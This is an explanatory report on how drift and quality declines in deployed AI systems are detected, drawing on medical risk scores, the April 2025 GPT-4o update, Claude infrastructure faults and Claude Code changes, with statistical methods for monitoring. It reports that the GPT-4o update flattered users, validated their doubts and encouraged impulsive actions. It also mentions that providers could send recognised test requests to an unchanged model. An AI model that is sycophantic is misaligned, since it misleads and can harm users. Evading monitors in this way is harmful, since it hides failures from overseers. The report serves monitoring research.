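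A 2025 study found drift in CAN, a risk score that the US Veterans Health Administration (VA) calculates weekly for more than five million veterans nationwide. The score estimates each veteran's chance of being hospitalized or dying within 90 days, and several VA offices treat veterans in the top tenth as high risk. The version studied was based on patterns in 2016 records and came into use in January 2019.

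In *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm*, Kolla, Linn and colleagues (2025) recalculated veterans' risk scores for December of each year and compared them with hospital admissions and deaths over the next 90 days. The share of veterans in the top tenth of scores who went into hospital or died in that time fell from 18.3% in 2016 to 14.3% in 2020, which meant 18,288 more false positives. Most of the change came with the pandemic.

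Two of the most common measures would not have shown this decline. The AUC stayed stable, and overall accuracy, the share of all veterans whom the score classified correctly, works out at 89.9% in both years. The score ranks veterans against each other and always marks the top tenth as high risk, however many are actually in danger. The share who went into hospital or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%, so the top tenth contained fewer real cases. On the study's figures, the score caught about 48% of these cases in both years, so nearly all of the decline came from the outcome becoming rarer. When Kolla and colleagues retrained the model without the inputs that had shifted most, the drift was no smaller, which fits this explanation.

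The drift still affected decisions. VA offices track the share of high-risk veterans who receive a visit for palliative care, which eases serious illness. That share stayed between 2.6% and 2.9% from 2018 to 2020, while the share of these visits that went to false positives rose from 61% to 69%. A manager who watched only the overall visit rate would not have noticed the change.

The researchers, some of whom worked for the VA, began their analysis in 2023 and published it in August 2025, more than four years after the last outcomes in the study. They don't report that anyone had measured the decline earlier. The VA held both the scores and the outcomes throughout, so lack of data can't explain the delay. To detect a decline, a deployer needs someone assigned to look for it as well as the data.

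### GPT-4o: three days

OpenAI needed about three days to recognise a bad update to ChatGPT in April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company began releasing a new version of GPT-4o on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday, user feedback and internal signals had convinced OpenAI that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday began restoring the previous version, a process that took about 24 hours.

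OpenAI hadn't announced the update, because it expected users to notice little difference. Before the release, some of its expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. The company's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new version seemed to like it, so OpenAI overruled the testers.

The trial was a poor way to find this fault. Users tend to like a model that agrees with them, so an overly flattering model may score well when a company asks which version people prefer. OpenAI had also used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to train the update, which it thinks probably made the problem worse. User feedback did help reveal the fault after the release.

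OpenAI gave users a first explanation within days and a fuller one on 2 May. It promised to announce even subtle updates and to describe their known limitations. But its 2026 changelog entries for new versions of `chat-latest` leave out how the answers differ.

### Anthropic's three faults of 2025

Later that year, three faults in the systems that run Anthropic's Claude models lowered the quality of some answers for about a month, even though the models hadn't changed.

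The first fault sent some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers set up for inputs of a different length. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) reports that it began on 5 August and at first affected about 0.8% of the model's requests. The share grew at the end of the month, reaching 16% in the worst hour, on 31 August, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025).

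The second was a wrong setting on one type of chip, which put odd characters or broken code into some answers. It affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 from 25 to 28 August, and Sonnet 4 until 2 September. The third was an error in a compiler, the program that translates code into instructions for a chip. It interfered with the step that picks the most likely next words and affected Claude Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

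Users noticed the drop in output quality before Anthropic's tests detected it. The first entry in Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), is dated 9 September, 35 days after the first fault began. In it, Anthropic says it had opened an investigation the week before and fixed two faults, and thanks users for detailed reports that helped isolate them. Anthropic closed the incident on 17 September and published a technical account. According to The Decoder, the company admitted that the problems had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

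Willison (2025), in *Anthropic*, quotes the company's explanation that its evaluations missed the decline partly because "Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes". If Claude writes a faulty line of code, runs it and sees an error, it may correct the line and still pass the test with the same score, even though the user has waited longer and read a muddled answer.

Privacy rules were the other reason. Anthropic limits when its engineers may read users' conversations, particularly those that users haven't sent in as feedback, so the engineers couldn't see many of the bad answers they needed to study. Anthropic was in much the same position as the sepsis vendor, which can test its software but can't see the patients' diagnoses.

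The mixture of faults also made the complaints confusing. Anthropic runs Claude on three types of chip and through several companies' clouds, so two customers using the same model could have very different experiences. The first fault affected fewer than four in a million requests on Google's cloud, according to a passage of the postmortem quoted on the forum Hacker News. One commenter who used Claude through Google's cloud had never noticed a problem. His own service worked well, but he would have been wrong to tell the others that they were imagining things.

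Afterwards, Anthropic promised to use more sensitive evaluations and run them in more places. An outside programmer quoted by InfoQ thought this plan relied too heavily on evaluations. He pointed to an apparent lack of unit tests, which check small pieces of code one at a time and might have caught the compiler error directly.

### Claude Code in spring 2026

Complaints about Anthropic grew again in March 2026, this time over its programming tool, Claude Code. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces them to three changes in the software around the model.

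On 4 March, Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default reasoning level from high to medium. At the high level, the model sometimes thought for so long that the screen seemed frozen, and internal tests had shown medium to be much faster and slightly less capable. Anthropic explained the change in a message inside the product, so the decline wasn't wholly silent, but users still complained that Claude Code seemed less intelligent. The company made the setting more visible, but most people left it on medium, and on 7 April it restored the higher default. Evidently, users who are told about a change may not connect it with worse answers a week later, or do anything about it.

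The second change, on 26 March, introduced a bug. Claude Code normally keeps the model's earlier reasoning in the conversation so the model can see why it made each edit. Anthropic meant to clear the old reasoning once, to make it cheaper to resume a session after an hour's break, but the software cleared it again at every later turn. Claude kept working with less and less of its earlier reasoning, and users found it forgetful and repetitive. The bug probably also used up their allowances faster. Anthropic fixed it on 10 April.

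Six days later, Anthropic added an instruction telling the model to keep its messages short, with a limit of 25 words between actions and about 100 words for most final answers. Several weeks of testing had shown no harm. While investigating the complaints, Anthropic removed lines from the instructions to see what each one did, and ran a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, and the company withdrew the instruction on 20 April, four days after adding it. Whether the figure is relative or in percentage points, it means at most three more failures in 100 tasks, which a single user could hardly measure.

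InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) notes that the symptoms depended on when people used the tool and which features they relied on. Someone who never left a session idle would have missed the memory bug. None of the three changes was active between 10 and 16 April, so a user could have seen the tool recover and then worsen. API customers saw no change, so the firm with the triage tool would have been safe unless it had built the tool with Anthropic's Agent SDK, a development kit that the changes also affected.

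Anthropic began looking into the reports in early March, but neither its evaluations nor its employees' own use of the tool reproduced the problems at first. Several things got in the way:

- The first reports looked much like the ordinary variation in user feedback.
- Many employees used a version for testing new features, not the one that customers had.
- The memory bug appeared only after an hour's break, and it had passed human and automated code reviews as well as several kinds of test.
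- Two unrelated experiments made the bug harder to reproduce. One of them changed how the tool displayed reasoning and hid the bug in most sessions, even when staff tried the public version.

Finding the cause of the memory bug took more than a week. Anthropic credits users who sent feedback through the tool or posted specific, reproducible examples. It published its account on 23 April, reset everyone's usage limits and promised that more of its staff would use the public version. Willison (2026) concluded in *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* that the complaints were "grounded in real problems".

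Even careful users can misidentify a cause, though. When one posted a long analysis of Claude Code's behaviour, a member of its team who writes as bcherny praised the analysis's depth but disputed part of the diagnosis. He said one setting named in the discussion only hid the model's reasoning from the screen and didn't reduce it.

Earlier that year, in January, an independent tracker that ran Claude Code on a set of programming tasks every day reported a decline. Thariq, another member of the team, replied that a fault had been introduced on 26 January and that the team had removed it on the 28th, as soon as they found it. It isn't clear whether that fault or chance caused the decline the tracker reported. A co-creator of SWE-bench, a well-known set of programming tests, objected that the tracker ran only 50 tasks once a day, too few to distinguish a real decline from chance.

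### Did GPT-4 get worse in 2023?

Somebody eventually found a cause in the cases above, but the most famous claim of decline in a language model was never resolved as clearly. By the summer of 2023, many users were convinced that OpenAI's GPT-4 had deteriorated since its release in March. *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (Chen, Zaharia and Zou, 2023) compared the March version with one from June and seemed to prove them right. In the paper's first draft, GPT-4 correctly identified 97.6% of 500 prime numbers in March but only 2.4% in June, according to Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*.

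The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor pointed out in AI as Normal Technology's *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?* that every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "prime" would score 100% and one that always answered "not prime" would score zero. They tried 500 numbers that weren't prime and concluded that both versions were mostly guessing. The March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version nearly always guessed "not prime". They also criticised the programming test, which failed the June version for adding text around its code but didn't check whether the code was correct.

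They argued more broadly that a model's capability differs from its behaviour. A model gets its capabilities from a long, expensive first stage of training, which the company doesn't repeat. Later adjustments are cheap and frequent, and they change which capabilities the model displays in response to a given request. On this view, the study found changed behaviour but no evidence of lost ability.

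Chen and colleagues answered part of the criticism in their revised study by adding 500 numbers that weren't prime. GPT-4's accuracy still fell, from 84.0% to 51.1%. The March version's score was above the 50% that a model would get by always guessing "prime". The choice of numbers probably explains the disagreement. Narayanan and Kapoor had left out numbers with small factors, whereas Chen and colleagues drew theirs at random, and most non-prime numbers drawn that way are easy to rule out because they are divisible by 2, 3 or 5.

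The revised figures also support the argument about behaviour. The prompt told the model to think step by step, but its average response fell from 638 characters in March to about four in June, just enough for "[No]". Without that instruction, the March version scored 59.6% and the June version 51.0%. About 24 points of the 33-point fall therefore came from losing the benefit that step-by-step reasoning had brought in March. Meanwhile, the older GPT-3.5 improved on the same questions, from 49.6% to 76.2%.

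For a customer whose product relied on that request, this was performance drift, regardless of whether the model's underlying ability had changed. Rewording the request might have fixed it. But the study was not evidence for the popular theory that OpenAI had weakened GPT-4 to save money. OpenAI denied that theory, and the researchers weren't proposing it.

### How much a complaint is worth

Users were right about Claude in 2025 and 2026, but a wave of complaints doesn't prove that a model has got worse. It can seem worse because people give it harder work and discover more of its limits as they use it more. Willison (2023), in *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced*, thought fading novelty was the more likely explanation for the complaints about GPT-4. He considered OpenAI's lack of release notes a bigger problem, since it left customers no way to check.

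OpenAI had a less conclusive case in autumn 2025, when users' complaints about Codex, its programming tool, proved partly justified. *Ghosts in the Codex Machine* (Tibo, 2025) reported that the Codex team had found no single large fault behind a steady decline, but had found several smaller problems and shifts in behaviour that new features had encouraged.

Complaints alone are weak evidence of degradation, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose a service has a real fault in 10 months out of 100. Users complain loudly in nine of those months and in 36 of the 90 months without a fault. Only nine of the 45 waves of complaints, or one in five, reflect a real fault. That is twice the rate for an average month, which is enough reason to investigate but not to conclude that the model has declined.

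Complaints are much more useful when they include something others can repeat. A user who saves 50 requests with their old answers and resends them after a suspected change gives the lab something to test, unlike a user who only says "It feels dumber this week." At Michigan, the nurses complained about something the hospital could count, and the count confirmed their complaints.

### The declines that nobody reported

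The documented cases are a biased sample. A decline becomes a case only if somebody notices it, finds the evidence and publishes it, so the sample favours large, sudden faults that affect many users, and organisations with researchers. The medical cases come from a leading university hospital and a national health system. A 20-bed hospital with the same alert failure would probably not have written a paper about it. The delays in detection are also probably shorter than usual, because the sample excludes declines that nobody has noticed yet.

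Counting published incidents is unfair to AI labs that disclose them, just as counting FDA reports is unfair to device makers that report diligently. Anthropic appears often in this section partly because it published two detailed postmortems, and the absence of a Google case doesn't show that Gemini has been more stable. Commenters on Hacker News made the same point about status pages. One argued that admitting a failure gives customers "incontrovertible proof" of it, while a company that stays quiet can expect them to forget.

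The labs also wrote the published accounts themselves. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's figure of 16%, or its statement that it never lowers quality because of demand. Some changes would be almost impossible for outsiders to establish if the lab didn't disclose them, such as Claude Fable 5's hidden safeguards, which Anthropic described in advance.

The table gives the answers for each case. Delays run from the start of the change to its repair or reversal, unless noted otherwise.

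| Case | What changed | Who noticed first | How long it took | Who was told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epic sepsis model, accuracy in 2018–19 | Nothing, so this wasn't drift | University researchers | About two years to publication | Journal readers |
| Epic sepsis alerts, spring 2020 | The patients, because of COVID-19 | Nurses | Three to four weeks from the first COVID-19 patient to the pause | The hospital's AI committee, then journal readers in 2021 |
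| Kidney-injury models, 2003–12 | The patients and the rate of injury | Researchers | Five years from the last data to publication | Journal readers; these were research models |
| VA risk score, 2016–21 | Hospital stays and deaths became rarer | Researchers, some of them at the VA | Over four years from the last outcomes to publication | Journal readers |
| GPT-4, March to June 2023 (disputed) | A new version of the model | Users suspected it; researchers measured it | Weeks from the June version to the first draft | The public, through the study |
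| GPT-4o, 24 April 2025 | A new version of the model | Some testers before release, then users and staff | Three days to recognise, five to reverse | All users, within about a week |
| Claude, from 5 August 2025 | Routing, a chip setting and a compiler | Users | 30 days for the longest fault | The public, in a log entry after 35 days |
| Claude Code, 26 January 2026 | The software around the model | Unclear: the team or an outside tracker | Two days | Forum readers |
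| Claude Code, 4 March 2026 | The default level of reasoning | Users | 34 days | Users, in the product; the public on 23 April |
| Claude Code, 26 March 2026 | A bug that cleared earlier reasoning | Users | 15 days | The public, on 23 April |
| Claude Code, 16 April 2026 | An instruction to write less | Anthropic, in wider tests that followed complaints | Four days | The public, on 23 April |

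## Who is able to detect a decline: data, access and statistics

The VA's risk score drifted for years, and Claude's answers got worse for weeks, before anyone confirmed the decline. Some of the delay occurred because nobody was looking, but some was unavoidable, because a run of errors can be bad luck and it takes enough cases to tell the difference. How soon a party can detect a decline therefore depends on how many cases it has data on.

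### How many cases it takes

Suppose a hospital uses software that flags bleeding in the brain on CT scans, and its sensitivity falls from 0.85 to 0.75. The hospital wants a test that raises an alarm only 5% of the time if nothing has changed, and 80% of the time if sensitivity has fallen to 0.75. Statisticians call the second figure the test's power. The test is one-sided, because the hospital is looking only for a fall. The standard formula for the number of confirmed bleeds it needs is:

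n = [z₁√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + z₂√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)²

Here p₀ is the old sensitivity and p₁ the new one. The constants z₁ and z₂ come from the normal distribution, with z₁ equal to 1.645 for a 5% false-alarm rate and z₂ equal to 0.842 for 80% power. The numerator is (1.645 × 0.357 + 0.842 × 0.433)², or 0.906, and the denominator is 0.01, so the hospital needs about 91 cases. It should raise the alarm if the software found 71 or fewer of them. Unchanged software would find about 77, and software whose sensitivity had dropped to p₁ would find about 68.

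A hospital with 20 confirmed bleeds a month needs four to five months to collect 91. By then the software has missed about nine patients it would have caught before its performance declined. If performance declines at 50 similar hospitals at once, as it might after a bad update, together they have 1,000 cases a month and reach 91 in about three days.

Pooling slows detection when sensitivity falls at only one of the 50 hospitals. The pooled sensitivity then drops from 0.85 to 0.848. By the formula, detecting that drop takes about 198,000 cases, which the 50 hospitals would need more than 16 years to collect. The number of cases needed grows roughly with the square of the factor by which the difference shrinks, so a difference one-fiftieth the size takes more than 2,000 times as many cases to detect.

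| Where sensitivity falls | Whose cases the tester counts | Sensitivity in those cases | Cases needed | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hospital, by 10 points | That hospital's | 0.85 to 0.75 | 91 | 4 to 5 months |
| One hospital, by 10 points | All 50 hospitals' | 0.85 to 0.848 | 198,000 | Over 16 years |
| Ten hospitals with a new scanner, by 10 points | Those ten hospitals' | 0.85 to 0.75 | 91 | 2 weeks |
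| Ten hospitals with a new scanner, by 10 points | All 50 hospitals' | 0.85 to 0.83 | 2,040 | 2 months |
| All 50 hospitals, by 10 points | All 50 hospitals' | 0.85 to 0.75 | 91 | 3 days |
| All 50 hospitals, by 2 points | All 50 hospitals' | 0.85 to 0.83 | 2,040 | 2 months |
| All 50 hospitals, by 2 points | One hospital's | 0.85 to 0.83 | 2,040 | 8½ years |

Somebody has to examine each hospital's cases separately to find a local decline, and pool the cases to find a small decline that the hospitals share. When only some hospitals have a new scanner, knowing which ones have it cuts the time needed to detect a decline from two months to two weeks.

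A body that pools data, as ECRI plans to do for the FDA, could also test each hospital separately, but each added test would raise the chance of at least one false alarm. Keeping that chance to 5% in a round of 50 tests would take about 216 cases from each hospital, or nearly 11 months of data.

These figures assume that the hospital knows the old sensitivity exactly, that the cases are independent and equally difficult before and after the fall, that the fall is sudden, and that the hospital runs the test once. They also assume that it confirms every bleed, whether or not the software flagged it. Detection usually takes longer when these assumptions are weakened. For example, if the hospital has to estimate the old sensitivity from its own records, it needs about 197 cases from before the fall and 197 from after it, so detection takes nearly ten months.

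### The cost of checking often

Hospitals don't want to wait five months to run a single test, but monthly checks raise the risk of a false alarm. If each check has a 5% chance of a false alarm and the checks are independent, a hospital has a 46% chance (1 − 0.95¹²) of at least one false alarm a year. Of 50 hospitals whose software was working properly, about 23 would investigate a problem that didn't exist.

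A cumulative-sum (CUSUM) chart deals with repeated checking by carrying evidence over from one month to the next. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025), a review of detection methods, recommends it for subtle, gradual changes. In the brain-bleed example, the hospital expects three misses a month from healthy software and five after the decline. It takes the midpoint, four, and keeps a running score:

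new score = max(0, old score + this month's misses − 4)

A bad month raises the score and a good month lowers it, though never below zero. The hospital investigates when the score reaches five. Suppose the software misses 5, 6, 4 and 6 bleeds in the four months after the decline. The score goes to 1, 3, 3 and then 5, so the hospital investigates even though no single month looked alarming.

With healthy software, this chart would give a false alarm about once every ten years. It would catch the fall to 0.75 in about five months. If the hospital instead judged each month alone and investigated only after eight misses, it would have a false alarm about every 14 years but would take almost ten months on average to catch the decline.

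*KAISEN* (2026), which concerns clinical risk models, reports 48 simulated runs at each of several thresholds, with a shift added partway through each run. With the threshold at four standard deviations, the chart caught 41 of the 48 shifts and gave 59 false alarms. At eight, it caught 38 and gave 11 false alarms. Most hospitals would probably accept three fewer detections in exchange for 48 fewer false alarms.

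Kundu, Doo and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Monitoring Bias for Subgroups in Breast Cancer Detection AI*, used a CUSUM chart to track a mammography model's sensitivity across 200 simulated batches of 1,000 images. After the hundredth batch, they added more images from women aged 80 or over, a group in which the model missed suspicious images more often. The chart detected the drop in sensitivity quickly, with few false alarms. But the researchers had the correct answer for every image from the start, and they didn't have to wait for biopsies because they counted an image as positive if doctors had scored it as suspicious or malignant.

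### When the correct answers are late or misleading

A hospital using a tool that predicts who will develop cancer within five years must wait five years for a complete set of answers, and even the best monitoring chart can't shorten that wait. Rotalinti and colleagues list reliable detection with sparse or delayed answers as an open research problem.

Hospitals never discover some of the cases the software misses because nobody investigates them. Suppose the hospital later discovers only 40% of missed bleeds. If the software's true sensitivity is 85%, it finds 85 out of 100 bleeds and the hospital records 6 misses, so the recorded sensitivity is 93%. If the true sensitivity falls to 75%, the hospital records 75 bleeds found and 10 missed, or 88%. Even after the decline, the recorded sensitivity is higher than the figure on the software's label, and the recorded fall is only about half the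 real one. Detecting the decline would take about 173 recorded cases, or ten months.

Successful treatment distorts the records in the other direction, as it did with the blood-pressure forecasts. If the sepsis alert flags 80 of 100 patients who would otherwise develop sepsis, and treatment prevents it in 30 of those 80, the alert's recorded sensitivity is 50 out of 70, or 71%, instead of 80%. The two distortions can cancel out, so a steady figure doesn't prove that nothing has changed.

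Hiring experts to check more cases is expensive, and the FDA is funding research into a substitute. *FDA Awards Cognita Imaging $1.29M to Validate LLM-as-a-Jury Evaluation* (Pennic, 2026) reports an 18-month contract, effective June 2026, to develop a "jury" of several language models that grades radiology reports. Cognita will apply it to about one million patient exams, whereas studies with human readers typically cover a few hundred cases. Radiologists will review the cases with the largest disagreements. The jury could make rare errors much easier to find, but like the automated comparisons Kottler described, it would miss a bleed that neither the radiologist's report nor the AI's mentions.

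### Looking for shifts without the answers

A hospital that can't wait for diagnoses can compare the tool's recent inputs, such as X-ray images, or outputs, such as risk scores, with those from a period when the tool worked.

Kore and colleagues tried both in 2024, in *Empirical data drift detection experiments on real-world medical imaging data*. They used 239,235 chest X-rays from a three-site hospital system in Ontario and a model that checks for 14 conditions. A test that combined images and outputs detected the arrival of COVID-19 after a delay. The researchers then changed the mix of patients artificially. The test detected a 5% increase in patients aged 18 to 35, but didn't detect an increase in patients aged 65 or over until it reached 30%. The researchers couldn't explain the difference.

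The test also needed a lot of images. With samples of 500, it never detected an increase in the share of male patients. With 4,000, it detected an increase of 40%. A large radiology provider might take 4,000 chest X-rays in days, but a small one would need months. A test that works without diagnoses therefore doesn't solve the problem for small hospitals, which have too few patients as well as too few diagnoses.

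In a later, larger test, Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues (*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts*, 2025) used the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals from 2010 to 2020. Their model predicted whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. They looked for shifts in the model's outputs and tracked some of these over a moving 14-day window.

The researchers found shifts when they moved the model from community hospitals to academic ones, but not in the opposite direction. A change in how often one hospital ordered two blood tests also produced shifts, but an upgrade to a third blood test at two other hospitals did not. The researchers then checked the deaths and found that the changes in blood testing had made the model worse for several groups. Its AUC fell by 0.12 for patients with respiratory disease. Retraining the model whenever the detector found a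 shift improved its performance during the pandemic.

This study is better evidence for label-free detection than the X-ray study, because the shifts it found mattered to patients. But the researchers simulated the monitoring on old records, and they needed the outcomes to learn which shifts were harmful. For a model that predicts death within two weeks, a label-free alarm gives at most two weeks' extra warning. It would be far more useful for a tool whose outcomes take years to appear.

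Label-free tests can also miss a change in something the hospital doesn't record. *Distribution shift detection for the postmarket surveillance of medical AI algorithms* gives the example of software that screens for diabetic eye disease. A company may validate it on a varied set of patients and then sell it mainly to clinics with poorer cameras. Tracking camera quality would expose the shift, but such details often aren't measured.

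These methods are useful for deciding when to pay experts to label cases. The hospital runs the cheap test every week and, when it finds a shift, asks experts to label a few hundred recent cases. This saves money in weeks when the test finds no shift, but it would miss a change in how readings relate to disease.

### Testing a model from the outside

Outside testers check a general-purpose model for changes by sending requests to its endpoint, the address where a provider serves it. They can do this in three main ways, which differ greatly in price.

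The most direct way to detect a decline is to repeat a benchmark. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) gave models from five providers the same investment decisions three times over 13 months, in 248,400 requests. The startups' founders differed only in name and university. One of the four models from the first round was still available under the same name a year later, and it still favoured founders from elite universities, but about four-fifths as much as before. A benchmark like this measures something a customer cares about, but it is expensive to repeat. The DailyBench project tested five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

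A cheaper method compares samples of a model's answers. *You've Changed* (2025) does this with simple features of the text, such as word counts. *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (Miao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) presents a test to catch resellers that secretly substitute cheaper models. The test asks a model to pick from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models pick some options more often than others, and the pattern helps identify the model. With 250 requests per check, the test was right more than 99.5% of the time for each of four models, at a cost of 0.3 to 4.8 cents.

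The fingerprint depends on settings as well as on the model. When Miao and colleagues kept GPT-6 Sol but made large changes to its instructions, their test reported a mismatch every time. *AgentProv* (2026) warns that a provider's system instructions can make text-based tests wrongly suggest that the provider has swapped models. It proposes comparing which tools an AI agent chooses, since small changes to the instructions rarely affect that choice.

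### Tracking token probabilities

The cheapest method uses the probabilities a language model calculates as it writes. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible token a probability before picking one. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) send the letter "x" every hour, ask for one token in reply and record these values.

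The values vary slightly even when the model hasn't changed, partly because providers process many customers' requests together. The researchers therefore average each token's value over two periods and compare the averages:

S = the average, over all tokens, of |mean in period 1 − mean in period 2|

To judge whether S is too large to be due to chance, they shuffle the readings between the two periods many times and recalculate S after each shuffle. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give an S at least as large as the real one, for example, they can conclude at the 5% level that something has changed.

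In tests on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models, the method reached an AUC of 0.915, meaning that a changed model scored higher than an unchanged one about 91.5% of the time. It could detect a single step of further training. A repeated mathematics benchmark reached an AUC of 0.878, and a comparison of text samples reached 0.670. The margins of error for the method and the benchmark overlap, so the method's clear advantage over the benchmark is that it is cheaper. At GPT-4.1's rates, using it for hourly monitoring costs $0.14 a year, compared with $332 for the benchmark and $146 for the text samples.

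The researchers then watched 189 live endpoints from ten providers, some of them for more than four months. They set a strict threshold to avoid false alarms and found 37 suspected changes, or nearly one per endpoint per year. None were on OpenAI's 19 endpoints, and 34 involved open models that anyone can download, whose users might expect them to stay the same. When the researchers asked four providers about earlier suspected changes, two didn't reply and two declined to give details, so nobody outside those companies can say how many of the 37 were real.

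*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) reports that only 23% of the reachable endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers' models, returned token probabilities. For the rest, it uses prompts on which a model is almost evenly split between two first words, so that a tiny change in the model shifts how often each word appears. This method reached an AUC of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year. In 23 days on 53 live endpoints, it found eight lasting changes, one of which was confirmed by a provider's changelog.

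But the second method works best at a temperature at or near zero. As the big labs remove the temperature setting, outsiders are losing one of their cheapest tests for the models that businesses most want to monitor.

### Why a detected change is not yet a decline

An alarm from any fingerprint or probability test means that the outputs have changed, but the change may be harmless or even an improvement. In one of the 37 suspected changes, the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed, probably because the provider had made a superficial adjustment to how it splits words. The model in Facchini's audit had also changed, but its bias towards elite universities had shrunk.

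To find out whether a change is a decline, somebody has to test the model on the task. The firm with the triage tool could keep a set of patients' messages that nurses have already sorted, and run the model on them again after each alarm. If the model used to sort 80% of a difficult set correctly, detecting a fall to 77% would take about 1,140 messages under the brain-bleed test's standards. Sorting that many would be a lot of work for nurses, but the firm can reuse the set and doesn't have to wait for new patients.

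A lack of alerts from a monitor doesn't prove that performance is stable either. The first of Anthropic's 2025 faults initially affected about 0.8% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. A tester who sent one request an hour would have had an 18% chance of encountering the fault at least once in a day, and one abnormal result barely changes an average. A one-token test could also miss a change that shortens later parts of an answer. A provider that recognised the test requests could send them to an unchanged copy of the model.

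Contracts are another obstacle. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Six had terms that restrict benchmarking, either directly or through broad bans on competing uses. The paper proposes legal protection for public-interest testing. It also found that none of the nine gave outsiders a way to verify that the model it serves is the one in its published safety evaluation. Such verification is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate labels each model with a code computed from its contents.

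### What each party can see

The developer can compare two versions of the system on thousands of test cases in a day, while the hospital has to wait for patients. But privacy rules limit how much the developer can learn about those patients.

Those rules can hide the numbers needed to detect a decline. Subasri and colleagues worked with de-identified records, withheld the hospitals' names from their results and suppressed any count of ten or fewer. If a shared registry suppressed the same counts for the brain-bleed software, it would show a blank both when the hospital had about three misses a month and when that rose to about five. With quarterly reporting, the registry would still hide the earlier count of about nine, but it would show the later count of about 15. Alternatively, the hospital could run the test on its own records and send the registry only the result.

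Privacy law can also be a reason to monitor for drift. Rotalinti and colleagues note that the UK's data-protection authority treats drift as a risk to the fair and accurate use of personal data. A hospital that cited privacy as its reason for not checking a tool could therefore be breaching the same law.

| Party | What it can see | What it usually can't see | Limits from privacy rules and contracts | What it can detect soonest |
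|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Its own changes, and old and new versions on the same test cases | Confirmed outcomes, and changes on customers' premises | Needs agreements to receive patient records, and may restrict its staff's access to users' conversations | A faulty update, before release or within days |
| Deployer | Its own patients, outcomes and working practices | Changes the supplier doesn't announce, and other customers' results | Can study its own records, but must protect patients' identities when sharing them | A large decline at its own site, within months |
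| Regulator, or a body working for it | Pooled results, if hospitals and vendors supply them, and documents it can demand | Local causes, and daily performance, which regulators don't usually monitor | Often receives de-identified data with small counts hidden | A decline shared by many sites, within days or weeks of receiving the data |
| Outside tester | Answers to its own test questions, and token probabilities on some endpoints | Real users' requests and outcomes, and the provider's instructions and routing | Has no patient records, and the provider's terms may restrict benchmarking | A changed model, within about a day; a decline, only on tasks it tests |
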